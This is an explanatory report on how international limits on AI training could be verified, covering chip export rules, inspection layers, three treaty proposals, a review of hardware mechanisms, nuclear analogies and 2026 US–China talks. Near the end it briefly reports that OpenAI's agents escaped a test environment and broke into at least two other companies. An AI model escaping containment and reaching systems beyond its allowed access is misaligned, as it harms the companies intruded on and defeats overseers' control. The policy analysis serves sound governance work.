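The law firm Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden throughout the chip supply chain, including for companies that must now investigate their customers' customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can help show where chips are, but checking who owns a customer requires corporate records, and a shell company can hide its real owner from a data centre. The bureau is accepting comments until mid-January 2027 and could still change the details.

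The bureau described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that officials in Washington also disagreed over whether to issue it.

The five listed countries have grounds to object that the rule favours American cloud companies in those countries' markets. The bureau listed them because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it will consider the quality of each country's export controls when it reviews licences. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. Malaysia began tightening its own oversight shortly before the rule appeared. Its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to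 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

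## Which controls could support an international agreement on AI training

The United States can impose export licences and cloud rules without China's consent, but an agreement to limit training would need both governments to cooperate, because each would have to let the other check how its chips are used. Each would also expect the other to look for ways to cheat.

### What inspectors would have to check

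Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks:

1. The declared work is what the chips really did.
2. That work stayed within the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no large groups of chips that it didn't declare.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30%. Meters and attestation could help a great deal with the first three checks, but they wouldn't help inspectors find undeclared chips, because those chips don't send reports.

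Inspectors also have to check compliance without learning secrets. They may need evidence from a model's parameters, training data and code, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them, including the cables, radio signals and anything staff carry out, and lets only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" leave. The locations of data centres are less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other even where their nuclear bases were.

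### Three proposals

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
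| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than a tenth of the European compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model.

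Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring. The number comes from the time a smaller group of chips would need to break the rules. Sixteen H100s, training in 8 bits at 50% utilisation, perform

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

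Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that could check compliance with a cap on training, a duty to test models before release, or restrictions on military models. They don't propose a particular limit, and their methods cover only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data that ran | Inspectors may not trust the chipmaker |
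| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chip time that the declared work doesn't explain | Imprecise readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret runs or sites | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that don't agree | Some people lie well |
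| National intelligence | Hidden sites and purchases | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Each layer is meant to cover all four checks by itself. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, it would go undetected by all three one time in eight. In practice the layers wouldn't be fully independent, since a state that intimidates its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But the layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could start with those.

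The "Pause Button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine controls in the chip (caps on operations, offline licences and limits on links) with registries, customer checks, export controls and production quotas. They compare it to income tax, where employers prevent most evasion by withholding tax before paying wages, and auditors look for the rest later. Similarly, a capped chip would stop an illegal run before it finished, and auditors would check usage logs and supply chains afterwards. An expert panel would revise the limit as algorithms improved, using broad tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute.

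| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Whatever rule governments agree on | Training above a ceiling that experts revise |
| Clusters covered | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Thousands of AI chips | No fixed size |
| Main check | Inspectors at declared sites | Six overlapping layers | Registries, logs and audits |
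| Depends most on | Finding small clusters | Devices that still need building and testing | Chips that can enforce a cap |

The Pause Button is the furthest from being usable because it relies most on chips that don't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is in place. The draft by Scher and colleagues could begin without such chips, because it calls for inspectors on site from the start and requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors can't determine.

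### How small a hidden cluster can be

Scher and colleagues also estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The last column below uses the same speed per chip as their 16-chip example.

| H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Starting to become quite difficult | 4 months |
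| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

The draft's ban therefore covers training well below the scale that intelligence agencies can be confident of detecting. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to police, since 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach it. But it would allow many of the most capable recent models.

Gaming cards make the bottom of the range even harder to control. Scher and colleagues say few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But by the draft's measure of chip speed, 38 RTX 5090s in one building would also exceed the limit, and they cost about $76,000 at their launch price. Read literally, the rule could cover a large gaming café, though the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

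Better algorithms would shrink the relevant cluster every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold annually. After three years, two RTX 5090s would be enough for what takes 16 H100s now, by the same measure of speed. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, one RTX 5090 would be more than enough.

This is why the draft also bans research into more efficient training, decentralised training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is still the least convincing part of the plan, because researchers can have ideas anywhere, without the chips and power that a training run needs, and many useful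 ideas would come from people working on permitted applications.

### Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for readiness and for how well they suit different kinds of agreement. The readiness scale has four levels, and a mechanism can have more than one rating if it comes in simple and advanced versions.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
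| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | On-site inspection, cloud billing records, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically, link caps built into chips |

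Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Six mechanisms form the core of treaty verification in the review: the four examples in the "requires R&D" row, physical inspection, and controls on the chip supply chain.

The conclusion holds for measuring what chips compute and for stopping them automatically, but it is too pessimistic about counting chips, because inspection and supply-chain monitoring are largely available now. Governments could therefore agree to declare and inspect their chips years before they could measure a training run precisely. However, Ansari cites work finding that the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

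The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on published work and not on a survey of experts. They may miss progress that chipmakers or intelligence agencies have made in secret. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating, so some mechanisms may be closer to ready than the table suggests.

On-chip metering may also arrive too late. It wouldn't be widespread before mid-2032 even if chipmakers started now. Ansari sketches a pessimistic case in which governments lose control of chip manufacturing by about 2032, and an optimistic one in which they keep it until about 2036. In the pessimistic case, some factories would be free to leave the metering out.

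### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection goes

All three proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then checks their accounts. A chip registry with inspections would work similarly. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Cameras and seals would suit data centres too.

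Arms control also offers precedents for numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors stayed outside former missile factories but could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. A similar arrangement at a data centre would show chips arriving and leaving, power use and network traffic, but not what the chips were being used to train.

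The comparison with the IAEA is weaker on the number of sites and inspectors. The roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would fill 2,000 sites of 10,000 chips each, nearly three times as many sites as the IAEA monitors. Placing one American and one Chinese inspector at each site would take 4,000 people, while the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's sampling scheme would need far fewer inspectors, but only with chips that can keep a reliable record of their work.

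Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border officials can pick up. An AI server in a crate looks like any other server. Epoch AI believes smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China. These chips would already be there when a US–China agreement began, and their owners would be slow to declare them without some form of amnesty.

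Chips also differ from civilian nuclear fuel in how they are used commercially. Most of the fuel stays in a limited number of specialised plants, while companies constantly buy, move, repair and resell chips. The same chip can serve a hospital and train a banned model on the same day. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer from a declared cluster and supervised destruction of broken chips. These rules would be a real burden for a cloud company that replaces failed hardware every day.

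An AI treaty may also have less room for failure than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Unlike uranium, a stolen or secretly trained model can be copied. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligent AI built outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Anyone who shares that view needs a stricter system than the nuclear one. A government mainly worried about an arms race might accept a system that catches most large violations.

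Ansari proposes moving in stages from national rules to bilateral enforcement and then a multilateral treaty, and says nuclear governance developed this way. The history only partly fits that order, since the multilateral Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, two years before the first US–Soviet treaty limiting missile launchers. Starting with two countries still makes sense for AI because the United States and China do most frontier development.

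### Who would hold the keys

If the US and China agreed to accept signed reports from AI chips as evidence, China would have to trust Nvidia, which puts the secret signing keys into its chips, not to keep copies for the US government. The US would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. China's accusation in 2025 that Nvidia's H20 contained a hidden off-switch suggests that there is little trust between the two countries.

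There is a stronger objection to remote off-switches. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving such power to the few countries that make them, and notes that the IAEA can't switch off a member's nuclear plant. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow methods that let a council of the United States and China disable chips when it can't verify compliance. A third country would therefore be giving two rivals the power to shut down its data centres. The United States and China would be better protected, since each has a veto on the council. Under the wording of the article on the council, each could apparently also block a surprise inspection of its own sites.

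A country that makes its own chips can avoid foreign keys. It can also build chips that never enter a registry, which is a more serious threat to an agreement. Strict export controls may encourage domestic chipmaking. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip development.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in chip factories and stop production wherever inspectors can't monitor it. China would probably see this as a demand to give up control of an industry it built to escape American pressure. The ban on research into better chips would also keep China's manufacturing behind Taiwan's. In return, the draft would presume approval for AI chip sales between members, so Chinese companies could again buy the best foreign chips. That is a substantial offer, but China would have to believe that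 a later American president would honour it.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, would need a special arrangement because Beijing doesn't recognise it as a state. There is a precedent in IAEA nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the agency and the United States even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Joint design could solve part of the trust problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same network taps and sensors, built to a simple public design that they vet or develop together. Each side could watch the factory, scan the finished devices and take random samples apart. The devices would stay off the internet, so neither side could use them to send out secrets or sabotage the cluster by remote command.

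Monitoring with separate devices, such as power meters, is more promising than asking either country to trust the other's AI chips, which are too complex to examine fully and expensive to replace. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A faulty power meter would cost far less to replace. But engineers still have to design suitable devices and test them against skilled attackers.

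### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in late 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The governments have not specified which incidents the channel covers or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

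Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" on AI and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he believes this, he has little reason to accept a limit on both countries. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but that call doesn't commit China to a limit either.

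Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. Chip controls would be little help in checking compliance with the military commitment, because counting chips or operations can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

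The announced outcomes include no limit on training, no exchange of chip inventories and no right of inspection. The incident channel could still be useful groundwork. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions later.

### The July 2026 employee letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for stronger tools. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

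In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support international work on technical and policy tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want governments to prepare these tools but are not asking them to slow development now, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

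The central request doesn't name particular tools. Baker and colleagues had already listed what the field lacks, including research funding, pilot projects and teams that try to break each method. AI companies could start some of this work without a treaty, for example by letting outsiders test network taps and power meters in one of their data centres.

Proposals that mainly limit training also leave a gap around automated development, the letter's focus. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models, partly because models in August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. If models can now do that, an agreement would also have to check what companies use them for. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting a training run, and warn that it might become impossible as models improve.
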